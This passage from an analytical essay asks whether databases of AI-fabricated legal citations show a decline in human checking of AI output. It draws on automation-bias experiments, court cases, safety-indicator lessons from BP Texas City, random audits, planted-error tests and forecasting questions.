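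Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Of these switches, 29 were right and 38 were wrong, so the automation bias rate was about 7% of all assessments. But the AI was right in some of the 560 assessments, so when it was wrong, it misled the experts more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent but seemed to make them larger, so deadlines may only partly explain lawyers' mistakes.

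*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed wrong AI advice 9% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention.

People seem to catch fewer AI errors when checking takes more effort. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If lawyers behave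 the same way, they will miss misrepresented holdings more often than invented cases, because misrepresented holdings are harder to check.

It is less clear how far these results apply to professionals at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their real jobs found weak evidence or none. The radiologists' results are a clear reason not to assume that experts are immune, although the radiologists were also rating images in an experiment, not treating patients.

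By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments. Researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance. This does not show that the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

These experiments show that people sometimes accept wrong answers from AI, but none followed the same people over months of ordinary use, so they don't show whether people accept more wrong answers than they did last year. A run of good answers may well make users complacent, but even the radiologist study cannot isolate that effect, because all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions.

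Bad experiences with AI might also make people more careful. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after AI has misled them. But students who check more will also discover more fabrications, so the causation could just as easily run the other way. The sample was not random, and the students reported their own habits.

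Even a clear rise in failures per AI-assisted filing would be weak evidence that human oversight is weakening. Complacency is a plausible cause, but so are less accurate models and old habits.

### The case that courts oversee AI well

The same record also supports a more favourable view of oversight. When there were 139 known cases, Fortune (2025) called them "outliers" among lawyers who use AI. Every entry also describes an error that someone found. Opposing parties want to win, judges must give reasons, and both can look up a citation, so courts may be better than most institutions at catching AI errors. In *Leiske*, the defendants reported the false material five days after the brief arrived, and the judge knew about it when she ruled on the fee dispute.

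Checking by authors can also get worse while checking by courts improves. Suppose AI drafts contain 100 fabrications a year. In the first year, authors miss 10 and courts catch 4 of those. In the second, authors miss 20 and courts catch 14 of those. The recorded count has more than tripled and authors have become twice as likely to miss a fabrication, but 6 still go uncaught each year.

The favourable reading depends on that last number, which nobody knows. The trial judge in the California dog-custody case signed an order citing two fake cases, and UNC Law Library notes that at least one judge is among those who still cite fakes. Courts also react differently to the errors they notice. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* criticises the Seventh Circuit for tolerating such errors in a bankruptcy appeal where a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated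 citations" in one side's brief.

When fabrications are caught late, someone also has to pay for the opponent's search, and judges spend time on hearings that a check before filing would have made unnecessary. Courts may well be good at limiting the damage, but that isn't evidence that the people who use AI are checking its output. The courts' efforts also don't help with government reports, which have no opposing party to check the footnotes.

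### From courts to AI elsewhere

Court incidents would matter far more if they showed how people supervise AI in general. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in 2025 that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to serve people. Competition speeds this up, since an organisation that relies on slower human judgement may fall behind one that does not. Losing influence in one area, such as the economy, also makes it harder to correct problems in another, such as politics.

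Recorded cases are relevant to a small part of this account. They show that some professionals under pressure will sign AI work that nobody has checked. Several of the lawyers in 404 Media's article had a deadline, and others blamed demands to take on more work. They also show whether an institution responds to its failures. After Renfer's brief came to light, the head of his office told staff to verify every quotation personally and required every lawyer to take two courses on professional conduct.

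But the cases cannot show whether courts still depend on people, or whether a loss of control in one institution spreads to others. They are also weak evidence about the kind of change that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, for two reasons.

Human influence can shrink without any erosion of oversight. A lawyer who writes her own brief has to read at least some of the cases she cites. If she switches to AI and checks the draft as carefully as other users do, nobody's checking has become worse, but less human judgement has gone into the brief. Growth in AI use is therefore close to the centre of the concern about losing human influence, even when people check just as carefully and oversight has not eroded.

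A fabricated citation also requires the AI to make a mistake, while people have most reason to hand over decisions to AI when it does the job well. Unread drafts with accurate citations never reach Charlotin's database. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), two litigators describe opponents' papers with real citations but no sign that a lawyer had thought about the case. One lawsuit quoted contract terms that were not in the contract. This evidence is anecdotal, since the litigators are describing their adversaries and inferring that AI was responsible, but a count of invented cases would miss most of what they complain about.

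It is reasonable to suspect that people with less at stake than lawyers check AI output even less. Lawyers sign their filings, face an opponent who wants to catch them, and can lose money or their careers, yet some still skip a two-minute search. However, AI errors outside the courts may be easier to notice. A programmer often learns that AI-written code is wrong when it fails to run, whereas a fake case in a brief goes unnoticed until someone looks it up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

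A count of fake citations is most convincing as a measure of human oversight for work that resembles a legal brief, in which a professional signs a document whose sources few readers will open. Consultants' reports, policy papers and academic articles fit that description. The count is very weak evidence of how well people supervise an AI system that approves loans or controls machinery.

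## Would the count give early warning, and what would do better?

The court count gives early warning only if it is a *leading indicator*, meaning that it changes before the thing people use it to predict. A rise would then give courts and governments time to act before something worse happened. If the count is a *lagging indicator*, which changes afterwards, a rise can only confirm months later that people had not been checking.

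### What makes an indicator lead

The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes a well-known leading indicator called the Leading Economic Index. It combines ten measures, including stock prices, building permits for new homes and weekly claims for unemployment insurance. Builders need permits before they start work, so permits tend to fall before construction does. The index turns around seven months before the business cycle does, according to The Conference Board (2024). It also gives false alarms. It signaled a recession from the summer of 2022 until early 2024, as CUInsight's *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession* reports, but none came.

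In workplace safety, the US regulator OSHA defines leading indicators as "proactive, preventive and predictive measures", according to ASSP (2019), a society of safety professionals. Injury rates are lagging indicators because they record harm that has already happened. In March 2005, an explosion at the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken a large reduction in personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*.

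The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) likewise concluded that BP's executives "relied unduly on injury statistics". Managers had concentrated on slips, falls and vehicle accidents while the plant deteriorated. Other measures would have given better warning. A required study of the relief valves was 13 years overdue, and operators had seen abnormal pressures or liquid levels in almost every start-up of the unit since 2000.

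A useful leading indicator must therefore change before the outcome it predicts, do so reliably, and change for reasons connected to that outcome. The economic index usually changes before the economy does, but it was unreliable in 2022. BP's injury rate changed for unrelated reasons, because preventing falls does nothing to stop a distillation tower from overflowing.

### How far the count lags

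The dates of five cases show how long some of the steps can take between a careless draft and a penalty or an entry in Charlotin's database.

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Brief filed, 1 March 2023 | Sanctions, 22 June 2023 | 113 days |
| *Jakes v. Youngblood* | Brief filed, 5 May 2025 | Opponent's reply, 27 May 2025 | 22 days |
| English decision to prosecute a child | Prosecutor's record, 21 April 2026 | Judgment, 29 October 2026 | 191 days |
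| *Gregoire v. SF BART* | Court order, 6 May 2026 | In the database by 8 May 2026 | 2 days at most |
| *In re Dayal* (Australia) | Court's referral, 27 August 2024 | Regulator's sanction, September 2025 | About a year |

Lawyers usually file briefs soon after drafting them, because briefs have deadlines. In *Mata*, Schwartz had at most two months between the airline's request to dismiss the case and his firm's reply. The court took longer to rule. Charlotin can now add a decision to his database within days, although he finds some only months after they are issued. He started the database in April 2025, so he could not have listed *Mata* until at least 21 months after the sanctions.

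In the English case, 169 of the 191 days passed before anyone outside the prosecution service saw the record. The Guardian understands that the invented case came from an AI response to an internet search, according to an extract quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

A count of disciplinary sanctions would lag even further behind than a count of court decisions, because discipline takes longer. In *Dayal*, a lawyer submitted an unchecked list of authorities generated by an AI module in his practice software. Charlotin notes that the regulator eventually barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years.

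The court count cannot give early warning because it records failures only after courts issue decisions about them. If many lawyers stopped checking AI output in January, the first resulting decisions might arrive in May, and delays in adding decisions to the count could hide the increase until autumn.

### Did litigants' failures come before officials'?

A measure that records one problem late can still give early warning of another. Each claim for unemployment insurance records a job already lost, but the Conference Board uses weekly claims to anticipate recessions. Fake citations in ordinary lawsuits could similarly precede failures in prosecutions, rulings and government reports, where the consequences can be worse. Demir writes that the problem "now reaches the bench", which suggests that it began with litigants and spread to judges.

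The dates seem at first to suggest that the count could give early warning of failures by officials. The five earliest entries in Charlotin's database, from April to June 2023, all involve lawyers or people representing themselves. The earliest concerns a Brazilian lawyer who gave an electoral court a fable he had co-written with ChatGPT. The best-documented failures by officials start two years later, with the MAHA report in May 2025 and the two withdrawn American rulings that summer. Most of the recorded prosecution cases came to light in 2026.

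But the growth in litigants' cases did not clearly come before the officials' failures. The MAHA report and the Canadian health plan, which both contained false references, appeared in May 2025, when Charlotin's database had only 116 entries. Most of the fourteenfold rise in American decisions from 2024 to 2025 came after that month. Nobody could have used the database as a warning, because Charlotin had started it only a month before the two documents appeared.

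Small numbers could also explain why judges appeared later than litigants. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that one tracker listed 1,345 incidents in April 2026, involving 803 self-represented litigants, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. With one judge for every 84 incidents, the list would have reached about 84 entries, on average, before it included a judge, even if judges had been equally careless from the beginning. Prosecutors and other officials are also rare. Vaquill found that only about 20 of the 1,492 American entries named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant.

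The events outside the courts are even harder to interpret, because most are known only from the press and were found only because someone happened to look. If people looked less hard in 2023, officials' failures would seem to start later than they did. There are so few incidents that finding one bad ministry report from early 2024 would change the order.

Even a clear sequence would not show that the count gives reliable warning, because a sequence that happened once could easily be a coincidence. The Conference Board can compare its index with many past recessions, while the court count has risen once and perhaps fallen once.

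If litigants' errors appear before officials' errors, the reason may be that litigants adopted AI first, even if neither group became less careful. Litigants could start using free chatbots without asking an employer, while many officials had to wait for approved software. In that case, a survey of how many officials use AI would give earlier warning than a count of litigants' fake cases. Using the count to predict failures in ministries also assumes that people check AI there much as they do in courts, which nobody has shown.

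Researchers could test whether invented sources became common in litigants' papers before government reports by looking up the references in a random sample of government reports from each year since 2022. The count might be useful as a warning for ministries if the litigants' papers were a year ahead, but not if invented sources became common in both at once.

### The near-miss argument

Safety researchers have another reason to count small failures. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury, a ratio he drew as a triangle. If the ratio were fixed and small and large accidents had the same causes, preventing small ones would prevent large ones in proportion.

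A fake citation that an opponent catches resembles a near miss, and a prison sentence based on a nonexistent case would be a major accident. Heinrich's ratio of 300 near misses to one major accident is doubtful even for the accidents he studied, so the estimate it gives for Charlotin's 2,334 entries, about eight major accidents, is meaningless.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, summarise criticism of the triangle. Heinrich's original data are not available, and his categories are so vague that other researchers struggle to repeat his analysis. Some critics argue that fatal accidents often happen without warning from earlier minor ones. One health care study found no fixed ratio, although several others found proportional patterns.

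Yorio and Moore tested whether small incidents predict deaths in the same workplace. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and estimated how each additional incident in one year changed the odds of a fatal accident the next year.

| One additional incident | Change in odds of a fatal year | After adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times | 1.37 times |
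| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | 1.01 times, not significant |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 times | 1.01 times, not significant |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

Small incidents came before deaths in mines, but mostly because busy mines have more of both. A mine whose workers lost more than 100 days in a year had 17 times the odds of a fatal year as a mine that lost none. Adjusting for hours worked reduced this to 2.7 times. The shape of the triangle also depended on how the researchers divided injuries into categories. The court count has the same problem with volume as the mine figures, because it grows when people file more documents with AI.

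A weaker version of the near-miss argument still holds, because earlier incidents at a mine helped to predict deaths there, and disabling injuries predicted them best. For courts, this suggests looking at how serious failures are and where they happen, which a worldwide total doesn't show. After one prosecutor cites invented cases, managers have good reason to check the rest of that person's work and perhaps the whole office's.

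In the most serious recorded cases, the court itself relied on the fabrication. One is *Payne v. State*, the Georgia case in which the trial court's order contained a prosecutor's invented authorities. Charlotin records that the state's supreme court vacated that order in May 2026 and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A separate count of such cases would be small, but each case would be better evidence of danger than a litigant's fake citation that the judge noticed and ignored.

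Even this weaker version depends on small and large failures sharing causes. In a mine, the same loose roof can bruise one worker and kill another. A lawyer who files an unread brief and an official who accepts an AI system's decision on a welfare claim may both be in a hurry. But the lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, while the official may have no source to check the decision against. Making citations easier to look up would help the lawyer without making welfare decisions safer.

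### When people try to lower the count

People judged by a measure often find ways to improve it without improving what it was supposed to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. If insurers or bar regulators judged law firms by their number of recorded fabrications, the firms' cheapest response would be software that removes citations to nonexistent cases before filing.

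Such software would save courts time searching for fake cases, but it would miss other errors. As Hicks notes, finding out whether a later court overturned a case requires a citator (a database that tracks what happened to each decision), and recognising a weak argument requires a lawyer who knows the client. A firm could remove every fake case name and still file unsupported claims. The recorded count would then fall even if nobody at the firm had read the cases more carefully.

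A proposed rule would encourage the same response. Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, wants filings to include hyperlinks to the authorities they cite. Charlotin supports the idea because the extra step should catch obvious errors before they reach a court, according to Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*. Links would also let judges check a brief much faster. But a filer can paste in a link without reading the decision, so a lower count after such a rule would be weak evidence of better checking.

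Certificates have a similar weakness. At Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the maintenance system let staff close work orders for repairs nobody had made, and that supervisors signed off on equipment checks that had not been done. A falling number of open orders would have looked like progress. Courts that require filers to certify their citations will likewise receive some certificates from people who checked nothing.

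Counting misrepresented sources separately would not make the measure reliable, because the count would still depend on opponents and judges noticing them, and they miss many.

### Random audits

An auditor would pick documents at random, whether or not anyone had complained, and check their sources. In England, the ruling in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* lists suitable places to check AI research, including the National Archives' database of judgments and the government's database of legislation. An audit could cover last month's filings without waiting for a judge to rule on them, so it could detect a change months before the court count does.

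The main cost comes from the size of the sample. Suppose that 1% of filings contained a fabricated citation last year and an auditor wants to know whether the rate has doubled to 2%. A standard formula gives the number of filings to check from each year:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With rates of 1% and 2%, the result is:

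n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The auditor would therefore need about 2,300 filings from each year and would expect to find 23 bad ones in the first year and 46 in the second. With only 200 filings from each year, the expected numbers would be two and four, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1% to 1.5%, would take about 7,700 filings from each year.

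These numbers are for all filings. If a fifth of filings used AI and the auditor wanted 2,300 that did, the auditor would have to sample about 11,500 filings and have a good way to tell which ones used AI.

Most of the money would go on paying people to read the cited cases. The ChatGPT documents that Liu and colleagues generated had about 11 case citations each, so 2,300 similar filings would contain roughly 25,000. Looking them all up would take about 840 hours at two minutes each, though software could do most of the lookups and leave people to check the citations it cannot find. Reading the cases to see whether they support the claims would take about 6,300 hours at 15 minutes each, or more than three people working for a year. PACER, the federal courts' records system, also charges by the page.

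An auditor with less money could check one randomly chosen citation from each filing, which would take less than 600 hours. The result would be closer to the share of wrong citations than to the share of filings with an error, but it could still show a trend.

Checking a few references in a long government report can easily miss the bad ones. An auditor who checked 20 of the MAHA report's more than 500 references at random would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding any of the seven that appeared not to exist. Finding at least one with 95% probability would have taken about 175 checks. To catch invented sources in such reports, it is therefore better to have software look up every reference and have people check the ones it cannot find.

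Audits would not settle whether a lower error rate came from more careful people or better AI models.

### Planted errors and errors caught in review

An organisation can measure checking more directly by planting false citations in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. It then removes the rest before filing or publishing the document. Liu and colleagues used planted errors to test software, and the same method would work on people. The organisation controls the number of planted errors, so a better drafting model does not affect the result.

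Planting errors also requires much smaller samples, because the errors are no longer rare. By the same formula, about 200 planted errors in each period would be enough to detect a drop in reviewers' catch rate from 90% to 80%.

The results can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 80% of the planted errors and 40 real ones, the drafts probably contained about 50 real errors, so about 10 are still there. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so the planted errors must include misrepresented holdings as well as fake cases.

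Planting errors mostly takes the time of the person who prepares them and the reviewers who look for them. A planted citation could also end up in a real filing, and a judge would be unlikely to accept the test as an excuse. Using copies of old briefs would avoid this, but reviewers who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual. A ministry could test its reviewers under more normal conditions by planting errors in a draft report weeks before publication.

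An easier measure to collect is the share of known errors that an organisation catches before it files or publishes a document. This requires only a log of corrections. If a firm finds 45 false citations in review and learns of five more after filing, it has caught 90%. But the share depends on outsiders. If opponents became more watchful and found 15 errors instead of five, the share would drop to 75%, even though the firm's reviewers had done the same work. The share also leaves out errors that nobody finds.

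Staff must also be willing to record their mistakes. The Texas City refinery investigated only three of eight known earlier releases from the drum involved in the explosion, although federal rules required it to investigate serious incidents and near misses. If a law firm punishes associates for every error they log, they will probably log few errors.

### Mandatory reporting of sanctions

In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Roberts also proposes that Congress require the Administrative Office of the US Courts to publish statistics on AI-related sanctions and fee awards. The office already publishes figures on sanctions against debtors' lawyers under a bankruptcy rule, and Roberts would extend this by amending the law that governs its public reports on judicial activity. He argues that the data would show whether larger penalties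 or judges' standing orders on AI deter people.

This would probably be the cheapest of the larger reforms, because clerks would record orders that judges have already written. The federal figures would also depend less on volunteers, search alerts and one researcher's spare time.

A count of sanctions would lag just as much as Charlotin's and would be narrower, because it would leave out the state courts and the many filers whom judges only warn. If judges became more lenient, the official total would fall even if people filed just as many fake citations.

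Congress could avoid some of these problems by requiring clerks to report every order in which a judge finds a fabricated citation, a false quotation or a misrepresented source, whether or not the judge punishes anyone. Each record should include the dates of both the filing and the order, so that researchers could count failures by when they occurred.

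## What has been forecast, and what the counts can support

Since *Mata v. Avianca*, several judges, a barrister and a programmer have predicted how the problem of fake citations would develop. Few gave a number or a date, but the later counts are good enough to tell roughly who was right.

### Earlier expectations

In 2023 Simon Willison suspected that the *Mata* story would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. For a while he seemed to be right. By Vaquill's count, only 14 of the American decisions in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer date from 2024, but 207 date from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. By May 2025 Willison was calling his assumption naive. The story did spread, and it probably frightened some lawyers into checking their work, though no database would show this. But many people started using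 AI for legal work long after the story had faded from the news.

In February 2025, Matthew Lee expected AI to improve so much that fake citations would soon stop being a significant problem. He has since withdrawn that forecast, but it was partly right, since Charlotin attributes the fall in decisions during 2026 largely to better models and tools. For it to hold fully, the improvement had to reach the tools that careless filers use and outpace the growth in AI use. Liu and colleagues conclude that free and low-cost models are probably not hallucinating less in legal work.

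The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit was too optimistic about AI-fabricated material in 2024 and may have been too pessimistic in 2026. In 2024 it considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the output. Many of the thirteen comments it received called the rule unnecessary, and the court dropped it, concluding that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem had grown and "shows no sign of abating" (Elrod, 2026).

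The brief in that case came from a law firm that was appealing a penalty for suing without investigating its client's claims. It contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. For example, it said an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had upheld one. The lawyer who signed the brief blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. She then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe this and fined her $2,500.

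The court's statement accurately described the previous year. Of the eleven examples Elrod listed from trial courts in the circuit, only one was from 2024. But the statement was badly timed as a forecast. Charlotin has 462 decisions worldwide from the quarter in which Elrod wrote, and fewer from each of the next two. Elrod also wrote that the problem has "no end in sight" because it arises from how models are built and trained, and cited OpenAI's explanation of hallucinations. The research behind that explanation, by Kalai and colleagues, also proposes a remedy.

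Charlotin told OPB in April 2026 that the rate was still increasing. That was a fair reading of the preceding year, but his later figures show a flat or falling rate over the next three months. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) went further, describing hallucinations in filings as "growing exponentially", and Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found an "explosion". If Charlotin's total had kept doubling about every 12 weeks, as it did from May to December 2025, it would have reached about 11,000 by 23 November 2026, but the actual total was 2,334.

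Forecasters on both sides have considered too few influences. Willison and Lee each focused on one, publicity or technology, and underestimated how fast AI use would grow. Those who expected the growth of 2025 to continue left out influences that could slow it, such as better tools.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

No expert survey appears to have asked for a forecast of these counts. The closest is The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026), which collected predictions from 85 people in legal practice, universities and legal technology. Its one standard question about fabricated filings was whether lawyers who submit them should be disbarred (48.1% said no and 19.5% said yes). The editor drew the respondents from his own network and warns readers not to treat the results as representative.

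Some respondents mentioned fake citations in their own words. Ken Withers, who heads the legal institute The Sedona Conference, wrote that the biggest surprise of 2026 would be if lawyers stopped citing fictitious law. Shaun Jamison of Purdue Global Law School expected lawyers and others to keep doing it. Both were right, but a few fake citations in twelve months would have been enough to prove them right. Remco Visser, co-founder of the company Saga, predicted that hallucinations would no longer be "one of the top problems". Nobody can score that prediction, because he did not say how to rank the problems.

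Fredric Lederer, a law professor at William & Mary, came closest to forecasting that human oversight would erode. He expected lawyers under time pressure to rely on AI summaries of large amounts of information without reading the originals. A court database could not show whether he was right, because courts don't issue decisions about accurate summaries that nobody checked.

Forecasting platforms, where people bet or vote on questions with fixed wording, normally require this kind of precision, but none of Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi appears to have hosted a question about the number of these cases. The nearest question on Metaculus, *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025), concerns a different kind of AI lawsuit. It asked whether a company would have to pay at least $100 million before 2026 over the data it used to train a large AI model. The sum and the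 deadline make the question easy to resolve. The 104 forecasters put the chance at 15.5%.

Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* has much looser criteria. Its rules require a direct link to a problem with an AI system or its misuse, but also exclude some incidents caused by user error. An unchecked brief could count as either misuse or user error. One commenter complained that the outcome would reflect the person judging it more than the question.

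A standing panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public has considered much larger harms than fabricated court filings. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* lists the panel's topics as catastrophes, major harm events, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government limits on releasing models. The list does not include the court count, which has yet to be forecast.

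### A projection to the end of 2027

The simplest method takes the latest total and assumes a steady number of new entries per day:

future total = latest total + entries per day × days remaining

The latest total is still the 2,334 that Robert reported on 23 November 2026, which leaves 403 days until the end of 2027.

| New entries per day | Basis | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Half the recent pace | 2,400 | 3,000 |
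| 3.4 | 10 October to 23 November 2026 | 2,460 | 3,700 |
| 5 | Most of 2026 | 2,520 | 4,350 |

The middle row is a reasonable central estimate. A newer total can replace 2,334, but the pace should come from at least a month of entries, because Charlotin adds them in bursts. Law Gazette (2026) gives his total for 9 June as 1,598, which is 53 more than five days earlier. Projecting from those five days gives about 6,600 entries by the end of 2027, while projecting from the nine slow days in mid-October gives about 3,200.

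The method can also be tested on past data. The next table shows what it would have predicted for 23 November 2026 from three earlier dates, using the most recent pace available on each.

| Forecast made on | Total that day | Predicted total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | 1,130 | 52% too low |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 1,700 | 27% too low |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 2,470 | 6% too high |

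The method predicted well six months ahead but poorly over longer periods, because the pace nearly tripled between mid-2025 and early 2026. If the recent pace is as poor a guide to the next thirteen months as the July 2025 pace was to the months after it, the total could reach about 5,500 by the end of 2027. It could also stay near today's figure if Charlotin stopped updating the list, which depends on one person's time.

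The list's total does not measure oversight. If everyone began checking every citation tomorrow, the list would still grow for months as courts ruled on bad filings they had already received and Charlotin found old decisions. It would then stay at a record high. Even in the table's lowest row, where entries arrive at half the recent pace, the total rises by 29%. A total above 3,000 fake-citation cases in December 2027 would therefore be compatible with a large improvement in oversight.

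### What the counts can and cannot support

The counts support forecasts of new entries over the next few months. Courts already have filings with fabricated material to rule on, and the projection from May missed November's total by only 6%. Courts can use such forecasts to plan for the number of these rulings, although the forecasts don't measure human checking of AI output.

The counts also support a forecast that self-represented litigants will keep appearing in the database. They consistently make up about 60% of the American entries, and few of them use paid research tools or receive large fines. Even at 1.7 new entries a day worldwide, Charlotin would add more than 250 American cases involving self-represented litigants by the end of 2027 if the current shares hold. These entries would stop suddenly only if free chatbots became much more reliable or courts stopped writing about such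 cases.

Forecasts of failures per AI-assisted filing also need a yearly estimate of AI use, made with the same detector in the same courts. That rate may become less useful. Joe Patrice, an editor at the website Above the Law, told OPB that AI is becoming so integrated into lawyers' software that rules requiring them to label its use will soon be pointless. If he is right, nearly every filing will be AI-assisted, whether a chatbot wrote the argument or only corrected the punctuation.

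The total count also can't test the forecast that subtler errors will replace invented cases. *Fletcher* fits the forecast, because the court's list of errors included no invented case, but to show a trend a researcher would need each quarter's errors sorted by type and an estimate of how many subtle ones courts miss. Some of these errors will never reach a court. A person interviewed by Law Gazette worried more about contract clauses that are real and plausible but wrong for the deal. No citation checker would flag such a clause, and it might go unnoticed until the parties had a dispute years later.

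The counts do not support a date or a probability for a general loss of human oversight. A forecaster would first have to define such a loss, and there are no past examples to show how court errors change before one. The count could even fall while oversight weakens. If AI stopped inventing sources, the count would fall towards zero, and lawyers could stop reading AI drafts altogether. Estimating the probability of a general loss requires evidence about who makes decisions in companies, governments and armies, and whether people can still reverse those decisions.

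### Three questions that could be scored

A good forecast question needs a specified source, because two lists can lead to opposite answers, as Lee's and Charlotin's did in the autumn of 2026. It also needs a fixed date for counting and a fair way to handle decisions that arrive late. The three questions below meet those conditions.

| | Lawyers' cases | Failures per AI-assisted complaint | Planted errors |
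|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How many American decisions dated 1 January to 10 October 2027 will involve a lawyer? | Will the federal civil rate be higher in the year to September 2027 than in the year before? | Will one organisation's reviewers find a smaller share of 200 planted citation errors in early 2028 than in early 2027? |
| Source | Charlotin's spreadsheet | The spreadsheet, U.S. Courts' case totals, and one AI detector run on 2,000 random complaints from each year | The organisation's published test results |
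| Cut-off date | 12 October 2027 | 31 March 2028 | 30 September 2028 |
| Late entries | Compare with 361, the figure for the same dates in 2026, also downloaded on 12 October | Count each year's decisions six months after the year ends | Ignore errors found after the draft's deadline |
| For erosion | More than 415 | A rise of more than 25% | A drop of ten percentage points or more |
| Against erosion | Fewer than 305 | A fall of more than 20% | No drop |

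Results between these thresholds should count as no clear change. For the first two questions, the thresholds are far enough apart that results would rarely fall outside them by chance alone.

The question about lawyers' cases is the easiest to resolve, since anyone can download the spreadsheet for free, as *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* notes. The question leaves out self-represented litigants because many of them lacked the means to check. A result above 415 would be only weak evidence that oversight has eroded, because lawyers will probably use AI more in 2027. The question should be void if Charlotin stops updating the list or changes his rule for inclusion.

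The rate per AI-assisted complaint accounts for growing use of AI but not for changes in the models. A rise would be evidence that human oversight had eroded only if AI drafts had not become less accurate, so someone should also repeat the 92 prompts from the Princeton experiment on each year's free version of ChatGPT. A test with planted errors avoids both problems, but its result would apply only to the organisation that ran it, and the forecasting question should be void if no organisation agrees to run the test.

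### How far a doubling should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false:

P(erosion given doubling) = P(doubling given erosion) × P(erosion) ÷ P(doubling)

Suppose that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that lawyers are checking AI output less than they did a year ago. Then the number of decisions per year doubles. The person judges that a doubling had an 80% chance of happening if checking had eroded, and a 70% chance if it had not, because AI use was growing quickly anyway. All these probabilities are illustrative. The new belief is:

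(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 33%

The doubling raises the belief by only three percentage points. Raising it from 30% to more than 50% would take seven such doublings, which would make the yearly number 128 times as high. Even that calculation treats each doubling as separate evidence, which would be wrong if growing AI use caused them all.

The answer depends mainly on the assumed 70% chance of a doubling without erosion. If that chance were only 40%, the same evidence would raise the belief in erosion to 46%. But 70% is easier to defend, because the estimated yearly number in the federal courts more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, while the rate per AI-assisted complaint may not have risen.

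A doubling of the running total would be even weaker evidence. At 3.4 entries a day, the list will pass 4,668, twice its present size, in October 2028. Because the list never shrinks, it would eventually double whether or not human oversight was eroding, so the doubling alone should leave the belief in erosion at 30%.

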